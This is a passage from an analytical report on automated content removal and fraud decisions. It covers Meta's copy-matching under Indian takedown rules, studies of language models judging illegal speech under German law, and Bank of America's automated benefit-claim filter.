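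When software restricts every copy of a post named in an order, one careful review can cover many posts. Reading all of the roughly 30,000 items Meta restricts in India each day would take about 830 reviewers at ten minutes per item. Checking the post named in the order before its fingerprint goes into the system requires only one review per order. A platform could also let the software restrict the first 50 matches, then have a person read a sample of the captions before it restricts any more. The reviewer could tell whether people were spreading a scam or discussing the news.

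To correct a mistaken removal, a platform has to delete the fingerprint and restore every post it removed because of that fingerprint. If it restores only the post whose author complained, the other 500 stay blocked, and the next search may remove the restored post again. The platform therefore needs a record linking each removal to the original order.

### Meta's 5.44 million restrictions

Copies can explain most of the increase in Meta's figures. At the official rate from March to July, authorities would have sent about 353,000 addresses to all platforms in six months. Even if Meta had received every one, it would have restricted about 15 items per address. The real ratio is probably higher, since Google and other services received some of the notices. Meta's claim that automatic detection caused the rise from 41,357 items is therefore plausible. But the additional items may not have been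 exact copies, since a loose distance limit or a keyword filter would also produce a large total.

According to Meta's *India* page, the company restricted more than 22,000 items in the second half of 2025, before the search for copies became compulsory, because of court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. That was over half of its Indian total for the period. It restricted about 9,000 more on directions from two ministries and I4C, and the I4C reports covered defamation and hate speech as well as fraud.

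Meta restricted 20.6 million items in Indonesia in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as in India. The two countries together accounted for about 96% of the 27.1 million restrictions it made under local laws worldwide. Meta says that more than 20 million of the Indonesian items involved alleged illegal gambling. An advertisement for a betting site usually means the same thing wherever it appears, so removing copies automatically is less likely to cause mistakes than it is with posts about politicians. Vengattil and Kalra report that Indonesia's numbers have been falling, while India's were its highest ever. Meta has more than 500 million users in India, so it would remove a large number of posts there under almost any system.

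Comparisons with other platforms in India are less useful. Google's figure covers requests from authorities and includes no details on automated tools, and X has not published recent data on Indian removal requests. Meta's total also excludes content it removed under its own rules.

### The posts about Rahul Gandhi

The most detailed evidence of mistakes comes from the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. Manu Jain, who runs its social media, petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 November. Jain submitted notices that party members had received between 29 September and 23 November, telling them that their posts were "unavailable in India". *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) lists some of the posts, including birthday wishes between party workers, a wedding invitation to Rahul Gandhi (the leader of the opposition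 in the lower house of parliament), and material about a lecture he gave at the University of Chicago. Meta blocked and restored the Chicago post on the same day.

The notices support the claim that Meta's automated system restricted these posts. Jain also alleges that Meta set the system to treat Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords, reasoning that they are the only feature all the posts share. That is weak evidence on its own, because Gandhi probably appears in much of what the Youth Congress publishes, so almost any error affecting its accounts would hit posts about him. Comparing the restricted posts with similar ones that stayed up would be a better test. If hundreds of other posts naming Gandhi remained visible over the same weeks, a simple keyword filter can't explain the restrictions.

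Matching could account for some cases. An order against a doctored picture of Gandhi might also have led Meta to block the original photograph, which would fit Jain's complaint that Meta blocked some posts months after publication. Matching would not explain restrictions on many different photographs unless authorities had ordered the removal of each one. Authorities may also have ordered the posts blocked directly, although none of the notices cited such an order. Meta could settle most of these questions by telling the court which earlier order and which fingerprint each post matched. If it can't do that for a post, its description of "100% identical copies" is wrong for at least that post.

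The Aam Aadmi Party, another opposition party, said in early August that Meta was repeatedly removing its Instagram posts, according to Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party*. Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October. By mid-October the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC.in), a digital rights group, had documented more than 200 takedowns connected with that year's youth protests. In a letter to Meta, the group says that several users received little or no explanation, while others learned only that an automated system had restricted their content.

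These cases show that the restrictions affect political speech and journalism. They aren't evidence of how often the copy-matching software fails, partly because some of the posts may have been named directly in an order. RSF, for instance, blames government orders for the removal of a journalists' video about land set aside for a data centre. If RSF is right, a matching error didn't cause the removal, and better software would not have kept the video online.

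Users can rarely tell the difference. Meta says it usually tells people which authority asked for a restriction, but it makes an exception for India and six other places, mainly because of legal obligations and "regulatory considerations". Surya reports that X told the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy that the IT ministry had requested a block on his satirical post. Raman Kumar, whose Instagram video on quotas for women Meta restricted, did not learn who had ordered the restriction or why.

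### The prime minister's post and the call for human review

In July the errors affected a post by the prime minister. During student protests over leaked exam papers, Narendra Modi posted a selfie video promising strict action, and Facebook briefly restricted it. Meta apologised and blamed a technical glitch. The IT ministry found that explanation inadequate and summoned a senior Meta executive. Meta then promised several extra layers of review by senior staff for posts by the prime minister and other prominent accounts, according to The New Indian Express' *PM Modi Facebook post removal* (2026).

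Officials met Meta executives in early August. IANS's *Government asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026) reported that they wanted greater human oversight of moderation. Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026), citing unnamed officials, reported that the government told Meta its software looked for "static" keywords and ignored context. In the officials' example, a government department had announced the extradition of fugitives who supported Khalistan, a proposed separate Sikh state. Facebook removed the announcement because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan". One official said that a person in the loop would have prevented the mistake. Neither Meta nor the ministry replied to the newspaper's questions.

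The officials' description of keyword filtering resembles Jain's, which makes the allegation about Gandhi's name somewhat more credible. But they were describing Meta's moderation in general, much of which enforces the company's own rules. Neither the prime minister's video nor the extradition announcement has been shown to involve the legal duty to remove copies. The officials also had a reason to blame Meta's software for removals that critics attributed to the government, while Meta has a reason to blame Indian law for political removals.

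The ministry made automated tools compulsory in February and asked for people to check them in August. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because the rule on copies already required such checks. But the ministry did not give platforms more time for them, and the limit was still three hours in late November. Extra review for prominent accounts doesn't help much either, because a prime minister can summon Meta's executives when his post disappears, while Raman Kumar has no comparable way to get an explanation.

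### The court cases so far

By early December, no court had decided whether Meta's system removes more than exact copies, or whether the rule requiring the system is constitutional. LiveLaw's petition concerns both its two reels and the rule. The Delhi High Court has issued notice on the petition, which only requires the other side to respond.

Meta opposed the Youth Congress petition on 3 December (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). It argued that the group should first have used the complaints procedure in the IT rules, and that a challenge to the rule is a matter between the petitioner and the government. The judges postponed the case to 18 January 2027 because the petitioner's lead lawyer was unavailable.

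The argument about the complaints procedure has some force if Meta can correct its own matching errors, as it apparently did with the Chicago post, but much less if Meta waits for the government's permission to restore a post. Resolving a complaint can also take much longer than removal, because a platform must restrict a post within three hours of an order but generally has seven days to resolve a user's complaint.

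Meta may also argue that the court can't hear a writ petition against a private company, since such petitions are mainly a way of challenging public authorities. *Instagram Account Deactivation Can't Be Challenged By Filing Writ Petition* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported on 30 October that another judge of the same court had ruled that a writ petition can't be brought against Meta's Indian subsidiary for disabling a user's account. The Youth Congress and LiveLaw have a better chance of overcoming this objection because they also challenge a government rule, and Meta's notices attribute the restrictions to legal requirements.

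The Supreme Court has yet to decide whether police may send these notices at all. *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in August the court stayed challenges to Sahyog in two high courts while it considers the government's request that it take them over. Those cases concern Section 79(3)(b). If the court struck that section down, police notices would lose their force, and platforms would have to decide what to do with the fingerprints they had stored because of them. Several states hold elections in early 2027, so even if the challengers win quickly, the ruling may come too late for posts that people wrote for those campaigns.

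## Judging whether new material is illegal with a classifier or language model

Unlike matching, a classifier or language model can help with a new post that no authority has ruled on, but only if it distinguishes illegal posts from merely offensive ones.

### Why illegal is harder to detect than offensive

GermEval 2026 was a competition in detecting harmful German tweets, run as part of KONVENS, a conference on language processing. One of its four tasks was to detect defamatory offences under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code (KONVENS, *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*). Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) reproduce some of the labelled tweets in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*. A tweet calling a named person a "red blockhead" is labelled as an offence, but one saying that certain journalists will be hanged in the summer is not. The second tweet is more alarming and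 might break another law, but this task covers only offences against a person's honour.

The labels follow six yes-or-no questions that researchers derived from the statute in 2019. The first three are whether the post targets a living person or a specific group, whether it is disparaging, and whether it is an opinion rather than a factual claim. If it is an opinion, the last three weigh free speech against the victim's honour: whether the post is an abusive insult meant only to defame, whether it contributes to a topic of public interest, and whether it goes so far beyond plausible criticism that its main purpose is to offend.

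The third question matters most for automation. A court would have to hear evidence on whether a disparaging factual claim is true, and the tweet doesn't contain that evidence, so the scheme leaves such posts undecided. Gnadt and colleagues treat them as not punishable, on the principle that doubt favours the accused. A good score on this task therefore doesn't show that a model can judge an accusation that a mayor took bribes, which is the kind of post a mayor's lawyer is likely to complain about.

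Legality can also depend on who is speaking and why. A slur may be abuse from a stranger and a joke between members of the group it refers to. The text alone often doesn't show which it is, or whether an exception for journalism or research applies.

Offensive posts are far more common than illegal ones. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) reports that labels for general toxicity outnumber labels for illegality by about nine to one in DeTox, a collection of German posts. If every illegal post in DeTox were also toxic, only about 11% of the posts flagged by a perfect toxicity detector would be illegal.

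### Scanning everything or answering complaints

Precision is even lower for ordinary uploads because few of them are unlawful. The table compares a system that scans a million ordinary posts with one that assesses 1,000 complaints. Both catch 80% of the unlawful items.

| | Scanning all posts | Assessing complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share unlawful | 0.29% | 30% |
| Unlawful items | 2,900 | 300 |
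| Unlawful items flagged | 2,320 | 240 |
| Share of lawful items wrongly flagged | 1% | 20% |
| Lawful items flagged | 9,971 | 140 |
| Precision | 19% | 63% |

The system is 20 times more likely to flag a lawful item in the complaints queue, but its precision there is more than three times as high. The higher rate of false alarms is realistic because people rarely report innocuous posts. The lawful posts they do report are mostly rude or hostile, which makes them hard for a model to distinguish from illegal ones.

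The 0.29% is the share of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found hateful under Twitter's rules. Some of those tweets may be legal, so using 0.29% as the base rate overstates the scan's precision. If only one in ten were illegal, precision would drop to about 2%. Even at the 0.29% base rate, the scan could wrongly flag only about one in 740 lawful posts if it were to match the complaints queue's 63% precision.

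Published test scores have the same weakness. Researchers usually test on collections in which a tenth or more of the posts belong to the target class, because a realistic sample would contain almost none. The precision they measure is therefore closer to what a classifier would achieve on a queue of complaints than on a scan of all uploads.

### Asking about one legal element at a time

Von Cossel tested a way of making a language model follow the statute more closely. The method, called Rulemapping, turns a legal provision into a tree of yes-or-no questions. The test used section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. In simplified form, a post breaks the first part of that provision if all three of these conditions hold:

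- It incites hatred, or it calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
- It targets a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual because of membership in one of these.
- It is suited to disturbing the public peace.

One post in the study describes "German potatoes", a slang insult for ethnic Germans, as a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out and replaced. A model that judged posts by tone would probably flag it. Von Cossel's own legal analysis applies the tree as follows.

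| Condition | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement or call for violence | Yes | The post says the group deserves to be wiped out |
| Protected target | Yes | Germans are a national group, and at about 90% of residents they are also a section of the population |
| Suited to disturbing the public peace | No | As the majority, Germans don't face a realistic threat of exclusion |
| All three | No | One failed condition is enough |

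The post is therefore not punishable under this provision. The result depends entirely on the third condition, where the reasoning comes from a legal commentary. Von Cossel describes the case as contested, but a lawyer who disagreed could see which answer to dispute.

In the automated version, a language model receives one question at a time, with short notes drawn from commentaries and court decisions, and must answer yes or no. Ordinary program code then combines the answers. The model can misjudge a condition, but if it answers that a condition isn't met, the post can't still be classified as illegal.

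The study compared this method with two simpler ones. A short prompt named the provision and asked whether the post was punishable. A long prompt supplied the statute, the definitions and the logical links between the conditions, and told the model to work through them in order. The long prompt contained much the same law as the tree, but the model could still give a final answer that disagreed with its steps.

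The test posts came from a set of 1,000 German posts, which combined material from court decisions, web searches and an older research collection with invented examples. Two paid lay people labelled each post on 15 legal elements, and a legal expert reviewed about a tenth. The main results below use the 868 posts on which the two lay people agreed. The published scores imply that about 80 of these were illegal.

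| Model | Tree: precision / recall | Long prompt: precision / recall | Short prompt: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |
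| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |

The study's main result is that, for the first three models, precision was 0.80 to 0.86 with the tree and 0.34 to 0.49 with plain prompting. With the other three, the tree either missed at least half of the illegal posts or still flagged more lawful posts than illegal ones. GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the illegal posts.

The method risks such misses because every condition must hold for a post to be judged illegal. If a model recognises each of three conditions in an illegal post 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it finds 86% of illegal posts. At 80% per condition, it finds about half.

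The labels are another reason for caution, because the main test leaves out the 132 posts on which the lay people disagreed, and these include many of the hardest ones. On the 102 posts that the expert labelled, precision with the tree fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 for the three best models. Only nine of those posts were illegal. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of them and raised five false alarms. With the long prompt, it found all nine but raised 22 false alarms. The tree result is based on only 13 flagged posts, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 82%. The tree therefore probably still has an advantage over the long prompt when an expert labels the posts, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

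Von Cossel works at a Max Planck Institute in Hamburg and at the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method, and ran the experiments on proprietary commercial software. The published data include the result for every post, so outsiders who obtain the original texts can check the scores. An independent test on a different statute would be more convincing.

Even the best result would not justify scanning everything. Mistral Large with the tree wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the lawful posts. If 0.29% of all posts were illegal, only about 15% of the posts it flagged would be illegal.

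### Does splitting the question help elsewhere?

Gnadt and colleagues tried several prompts on the defamation task with four open models of up to 26 billion parameters. Asking the six questions separately worked best on average and for three of the four models. The strongest, Google's Gemma-4 26B, did better with all six questions in a single prompt. They also discuss a 2025 study of section 130 in which models did better with general legal descriptions than with detailed ones, the opposite of their own overall result.

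*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, October 2026) found less support for splitting. It tested six structured decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and score each one, alongside several other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each of the four English datasets used its own research definition of hate speech, not a statute. On three of them, dividing the definition into two or three questions significantly improved results in six of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. On the fourth, it never helped significantly. Neither OpenAI model gained significantly from it on any dataset.

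These findings conflict less than they appear to. Most of the gains that Paschalides and colleagues found came from fewer false alarms. One small model had labelled almost every comment in a dataset as hateful, and it improved greatly once it had to check whether the comment targeted anyone's identity. The models in von Cossel's study also flagged far too much with a plain prompt. Splitting the decision seems to help a model that flags too readily, but it makes a more balanced model miss posts it should flag.

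A firm can sometimes get the same benefit as splitting the question, with less effort, by changing the model's decision threshold. Paschalides and colleagues chose new thresholds for three models using 200 labelled posts per dataset. In nine comparisons, splitting the question did better than changing the threshold once and worse three times, and the other five were inconclusive.

They also tested whether models do better when the prompt includes the definition. For the six decision models and a seventh model trained to apply written policies, adding it significantly improved eight of 28 results and worsened eight. It changed up to 28% of a model's answers. The test did not cover the two OpenAI models. A firm that plans to respond to a new law by pasting it into the prompt should therefore first try the new prompt on a few hundred posts that lawyers have labelled under that law.

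The more dependable advantage of separate questions is that they leave a record of the model's answers. If a platform removes a post because a model found a protected target, a call for violence and a threat to public peace, a reviewer can check each finding. The record makes wrong answers easier to find, but it doesn't show that the answers are right.

### Training a model on labelled posts

A firm with enough labelled examples can train a model instead of relying on instructions. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) did this for the winning entry in the GermEval defamation task, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*. They trained nine versions of two fairly small language models, LLäMmlein-7B and Phi-4, and combined their votes on each tweet. The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets, of which 415, or about 13%, counted as offences.

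The competition ranked entries by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for illegal and lawful tweets. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Labelling every tweet lawful would score about 0.47. The winners scored 0.83 on 577 unseen tweets. In their own earlier tests, a much larger model, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 0.71 with the best prompt they could find and 0.84 after training.

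Gnadt and colleagues got a score of 0.73 from Gemma-4 26B with instructions and examples, and 0.74 from a much smaller Gemma model that they trained, but the two models make opposite errors. The table applies each model's precision and recall to 1,000 tweets, of which 127 are illegal.

| | Illegal tweets found | Illegal tweets missed | Lawful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, instructions and examples | 94 | 33 | 117 |
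| Smaller Gemma-4 model, trained | 55 | 72 | 23 |

A firm that wants to find cases for reviewers would prefer the first model. If the software removed posts without review, the second would take down less lawful speech but leave most of the illegal tweets online. A firm that compared only macro-F1 would see almost no difference between them.

A model may perform worse on material that differs from its training examples. All the GermEval tweets came from one right-wing extremist network between December 2014 and July 2016, and Steigerwald and colleagues warn that their system would need new tests before anyone used it on another platform, language or legal system. A classifier that Paschalides and colleagues trained on one set of comments scored about 0.8 on similar comments but 0.27 on specially constructed test sentences. A platform that trains a model on last year's complaints should expect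 some decline when the law or the topics of public debate change.

### Errors that recur

The most common error is treating offensive posts as illegal or hateful. On a dataset that separates hateful, offensive and normal posts, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the hateful posts in the same dataset, but about half of the posts it flagged were not hateful.

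A model may also apply the wrong law. Von Cossel found that most of the plain prompts flagged posts denying the Holocaust, although the question concerned only section 130(1) and Holocaust denial is a separate offence under section 130(3). A firm might remove such a post anyway, but it would then give the user the wrong legal reason, and a court could find that the post did not meet the conditions of the cited provision.

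Some of those prompts flagged posts that merely mentioned Holocaust denial. Mistaking quotation for endorsement also caused some of the false alarms that Tonneau and colleagues found in tweets. Newer models may make this mistake less often. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck, the set of constructed sentences, which includes negated insults and statements rejecting hate speech. Real posts are harder to judge, because a person may quote an insult and signal disapproval only through a picture, an earlier post or a reputation for sarcasm.

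Keyword triggers are a cruder version of the same problem. One filter reportedly removed an Indian government announcement because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan". Keyword triggers can also inflate test scores. Gnadt and colleagues built a simple program that gave each tweet the label of the labelled tweet with the most similar wording. The program applied no legal rules but scored 0.64, higher than most versions of three of their four language models. In tweets from a single network, vocabulary evidently predicts many of the labels. A model that relied on the same shortcut would seem accurate until people began using different words.

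Performance also varies by language, both on hate speech, as Tonneau and colleagues found, and on legal knowledge. Von Cossel cites a benchmark of law exam questions on which models did worse in German than in English, and notes that German courts publish only about 1% of their decisions. Models therefore have few examples of how judges apply a vague phrase such as "public peace".

A wrong answer with convincing reasons is especially dangerous when a reviewer has little time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates and access to a database of statutes and past rulings.

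On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Bielik 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet got 20 right but reached only 30 of the 50 questions within the hour, because of limits on how often the team could call it. The models then wrote a judgment on a fictional case, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and all three received no points for their use of legal provisions. Some cited articles that don't exist, and others applied real ones to the wrong issue.

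The examiners nevertheless found the two larger models' judgments convincing at first, and noticed the faulty reasoning only on closer reading. Karp and colleagues also gave the three judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct analysis, and it awarded each between 85 and 90 points. It gave each one 28 points for the legal provisions, for which the examiners had given zero. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that a second model will catch the first one's legal mistakes.

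In the same study, GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on formal yes-or-no points across 101 past cases, such as whether the appellant had notified the contracting authority. These points resemble the first checks on a removal request, where the firm looks for a signature, a link to the post and a statement of good faith.

### What the tests show about late-2026 models

GPT-6 Sol is the newest general-purpose model in these tests, but Paschalides and colleagues tested it on research definitions rather than on a law. The newest OpenAI model tested on German criminal law was GPT-5.5, in a version from April 2026. When Gnadt and colleagues gave it just the names of the offences, it scored 0.44 on the defamation task, lower than it would have scored by labelling every tweet lawful. Its score was 0.72 when they gave it the six separate questions and some examples, which suggests that the instructions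 caused much of the weakness.

Both teams also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. The studies by von Cossel and by Karp and colleagues rest mainly on models from 2024 and 2025, and the Polish exam results in particular are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. A late-2026 model that could reason at length would probably beat most of the scores above, but none of these studies measured by how much. It still couldn't establish by reasoning alone facts such as whether the mayor took the bribe.

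Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-6 Sol typically took 1.4 seconds per text and cost $1.18 per 1,000 texts. At that price, assessing the roughly 1,950 web addresses that Indian authorities report each day would cost about $2.30. Longer posts, legal notes and reasoning would cost more, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to about $230 a day, far less than the pay of 54 reviewers. A platform with a deadline of hours has time to ask a model many questions about each post, so the deadline doesn't justify relying on one short prompt.

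### Abstaining, ranking and presenting arguments

All the main scores above come from systems that had to answer yes or no. A firm can instead let the model leave a case undecided. Gemma-4 26B did this without being instructed to. Gnadt and colleagues asked it, without giving examples, whether each tweet had a specific target. In 648 cases, about a fifth of the tweets, it responded with a request for more information. This was often reasonable, because a tweet about what "they" have done doesn't reveal who they are. When the prompt included examples with yes-or-no answers, the model almost always answered yes or no. The examples improved its scores but hid the cases in which it lacked the information to decide.

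An abstention is useful if it leads to further review. The software could retrieve the conversation around the post and run the model again, or send the post to a reviewer along with the question the model couldn't resolve. Without further review, the platform will remove the post or refuse to remove it when the deadline arrives, with that question still unresolved.

The firm can also send uncertain posts to a stronger model. Paschalides and colleagues used Laya, a small and very fast model, for most posts and passed the 20% it classified with the lowest confidence to GPT-6 Sol. This improved the results on all three datasets, in one case from 0.66 to 0.73. Passing the same share to GPT-5.6 Luna made the results worse on one dataset. The second model has to be better at the specific task, and a model with a good general reputation may not be.

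Von Cossel proposes screening all posts with a short, cheap prompt, applying the tree to those it flags, and sending the posts flagged at both stages to experts. Experts would read far fewer false alarms, but each stage would also miss some illegal posts. With GPT-4o, the short prompt finds 91% of illegal posts and the tree finds 84%. If the two stages' misses are independent, only about 76% of illegal posts would reach an expert.

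Gnadt and colleagues recommend their models for ranking posts for human review rather than for deciding alone, since even the best configuration of each model missed between 26% and 57% of the offences. In a scan of all uploads, nobody reads the posts at the bottom of the list, so a low score has much the same effect as a decision to leave the post up. A complaint needs an answer whatever its score, so ranking complaints determines only which are answered first. A ranking mistake then delays an answer by hours rather than causing a wrong decision, provided that reviewers reach the end of the list before the deadline.

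A firm must also decide what to show the person who makes the final choice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) based posts on German criminal cases and had 450 people in Germany report them. Each participant had to choose the provision that an illegal post broke. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short justification, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. The researchers deliberately made the help wrong for one of the two illegal posts each assisted participant saw.

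When the assistance was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, people who saw a single suggestion did slightly better, at 87% against 82%, but that difference could be due to chance. On these figures, a single suggestion leads to more correct choices only if the model is right more than about 86% of the time. Judging by the precision figures on German law above, many models don't seem to reach that level on hard complaints, although choosing a provision is a different task from deciding whether a post is illegal.

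Participants who saw arguments took a median of 236 seconds to decide, against 204 for those who saw a single suggestion, a small delay under a deadline of hours. The arguments did not make participants more restrained. When the assistance pointed to a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments still chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. The participants were ordinary internet users rather than trained moderators. All the posts in this comparison were illegal, so the experiment tested whether people could identify the right law, but not whether they would leave a lawful post alone.

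## Stopping payments and freezing accounts on suspicion of fraud

Banks also make compliance decisions under deadlines, from ten seconds for an instant transfer to several weeks for a disputed withdrawal. They use software to stop suspicious payments before the money leaves and to decide whether a customer who reports a theft is telling the truth. A mistake in the second kind of decision can leave a theft victim without the money and suspected of fraud.

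### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer orders a payment, the bank's software first applies fixed rules for known fraud risks, such as blocking transfers to an account that victims have reported. A classifier then scores the payment for fraud risk. A payment with a low score goes through, and one with a middling score may lead to a warning or a request for confirmation. If the score is above the bank's threshold, the bank refuses the payment or holds it for an analyst to review.

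The classifier learns from imperfect labels. Customers may take weeks to notice a theft, so some recent frauds are still labelled as genuine payments. When the bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

Fraud is also rare, so screening payments for it produces many false alerts, as scanning ordinary posts does. Suppose a bank handles a million payments in a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. The table compares two thresholds, using invented error rates.

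| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments held | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of genuine payments held | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Genuine payments held | 4,999 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 857 hours | 183 hours |
| Analysts needed that day | 143 | 31 |

With the lower threshold, the bank stops 40 more frauds but delays about 4,000 more honest customers and needs 112 more analysts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of each payment, which the bank knows. If holding a payment costs $8 in staff time and annoyance, and review always catches the fraud, the bank should hold any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds $8 divided by the amount. The threshold is 20% for a $40 payment and 0.2% for a $4,000 one.

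Instant transfers leave no time for an analyst to review them, so at the lower threshold the bank would refuse payments from nearly 5,000 honest customers a day. Most of them can call the bank and try again. Freezing an account does more harm, because the customer loses access to all the money in it.

### The deadlines for a disputed withdrawal

An American who finds an unfamiliar withdrawal can send the bank a notice of error. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, then require the bank to investigate.

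| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Investigate and report the result | Ten business days from the notice |
| The same, if the bank provisionally credits the disputed sum within those ten days | 45 calendar days |
| The same, with the credit, for debit card purchases in shops, transfers from outside the country and new accounts | 90 calendar days |
| Correct an error after finding one | One business day |
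| Explain a finding that there was no error | Three business days after the investigation |

The 90-day limit doesn't apply to cash machine withdrawals. The bank may reject a claim only if a good-faith investigation gives it a reasonable basis to do so. If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

The provisional credit lets an honest customer pay the rent while the bank investigates, but a dishonest one can withdraw it and disappear.

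### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid debit cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 states. Until late September 2020, its staff investigated disputed withdrawals. This could include comparing where the withdrawal was made with where the customer lived, checking camera footage from the bank's own cash machines and contacting the customer. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) describes what replaced these steps after the number of dispute notices surged that summer.

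From 28 September 2020, the bank ran each notice through an automated filter with three indicators. If a notice met any one of them, the bank froze the customer's account and concluded without further investigation that no error had occurred.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), every claim about an unauthorised cash machine withdrawal triggered the first indicator, so the filter couldn't separate false claims from genuine ones among them. Its recall was 100%, and its precision was the share of those claims that were false. If 40% of them were false, 60% of the denials were wrong.

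Lindsay McClure, one of the plaintiffs, was near San Diego when somebody withdrew $1,003 from her account in Los Angeles, about 127 miles away. She told the bank this when she filed her claim the next morning. The bank rejected the claim in a letter dated one business day later. The only reason it gave was its belief that the account or the claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity". Under the old procedure, an investigator might have believed her because of the location alone. The bank repaid her after 57 days, with a letter dated the day after she sued.

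A frozen account could not receive new benefits either. In California, the bank generally sent customers to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) to prove their identity. EDD was answering and resolving only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The CFPB found that the bank had not warned EDD about the filter or the freezes. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Some customers went months without access to their benefits, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed.

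Customers had to report thefts by phone. Between September and December 2020, they waited more than an hour on average to reach the claims division, which was closed on Sundays.

The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 California claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Kuang Ting Chong had received a letter in early September confirming that a $1,000 credit was permanent. A month later the bank reversed the credit, which left his account with a negative balance that his next benefits went toward covering. He got the $1,000 back in December, after he sued.

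In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself. It kept using the filter to reject claims until 8 June 2021, when an injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) took effect. The injunction barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it resolved Californian claims.

By then the filter had rejected about 188,000 notices from customers whom the CFPB classed as wrongly denied. The order doesn't state how many of the filter's other rejections were correct, so we can't calculate an error rate from that figure.

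### Deadline, volume or cost

The ten-day deadline explains little of this. The bank rejected McClure's claim in one business day and could have taken 45 calendar days if it had provisionally credited her. No deadline required it to freeze accounts. The deadline also can't explain the 11,000 reversals, since the bank had already finished those investigations.

Volume explains much more. In an internal presentation from September 2020, quoted in the CFPB's order, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". According to the CFPB, the bank did miss some deadlines, so it did have a backlog.

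But "unmanageable" partly meant expensive. At an hour per notice, and with the same allowance for unproductive time as in the staffing estimates for removal orders, the 188,000 notices would have taken about 250,000 paid hours, or $5 million at $20 an hour. At three hours per notice and twice the wage, the cost would have been $30 million. Even that is small for a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets, though neither estimate accounts for the claims the filter rejected correctly, which also needed investigation, or the difficulty of training several hundred investigators during a pandemic.

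The fear of paying criminals was probably a stronger motive than the wages. According to the CFPB press release *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, many people had their cards compromised, but a significant number of criminals also obtained benefits and then filed false claims to get more. The bank has described the episode in court as perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in American history. Every provisional credit was a possible loss, and the bank could investigate for only ten days before it had to give one. The deadline added some pressure, but it doesn't justify a filter that ignored the evidence.

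The bank might also have prevented some of the claims. It had been putting security chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014, but until July 2021 the Californian benefit cards had only magnetic stripes, which are easier to copy. According to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank answered that its contract with the state didn't require chips. The state paid nothing for the service, and the bank earned money from transaction fees and other income on the cards.

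### Penalties, redress and the lawsuit

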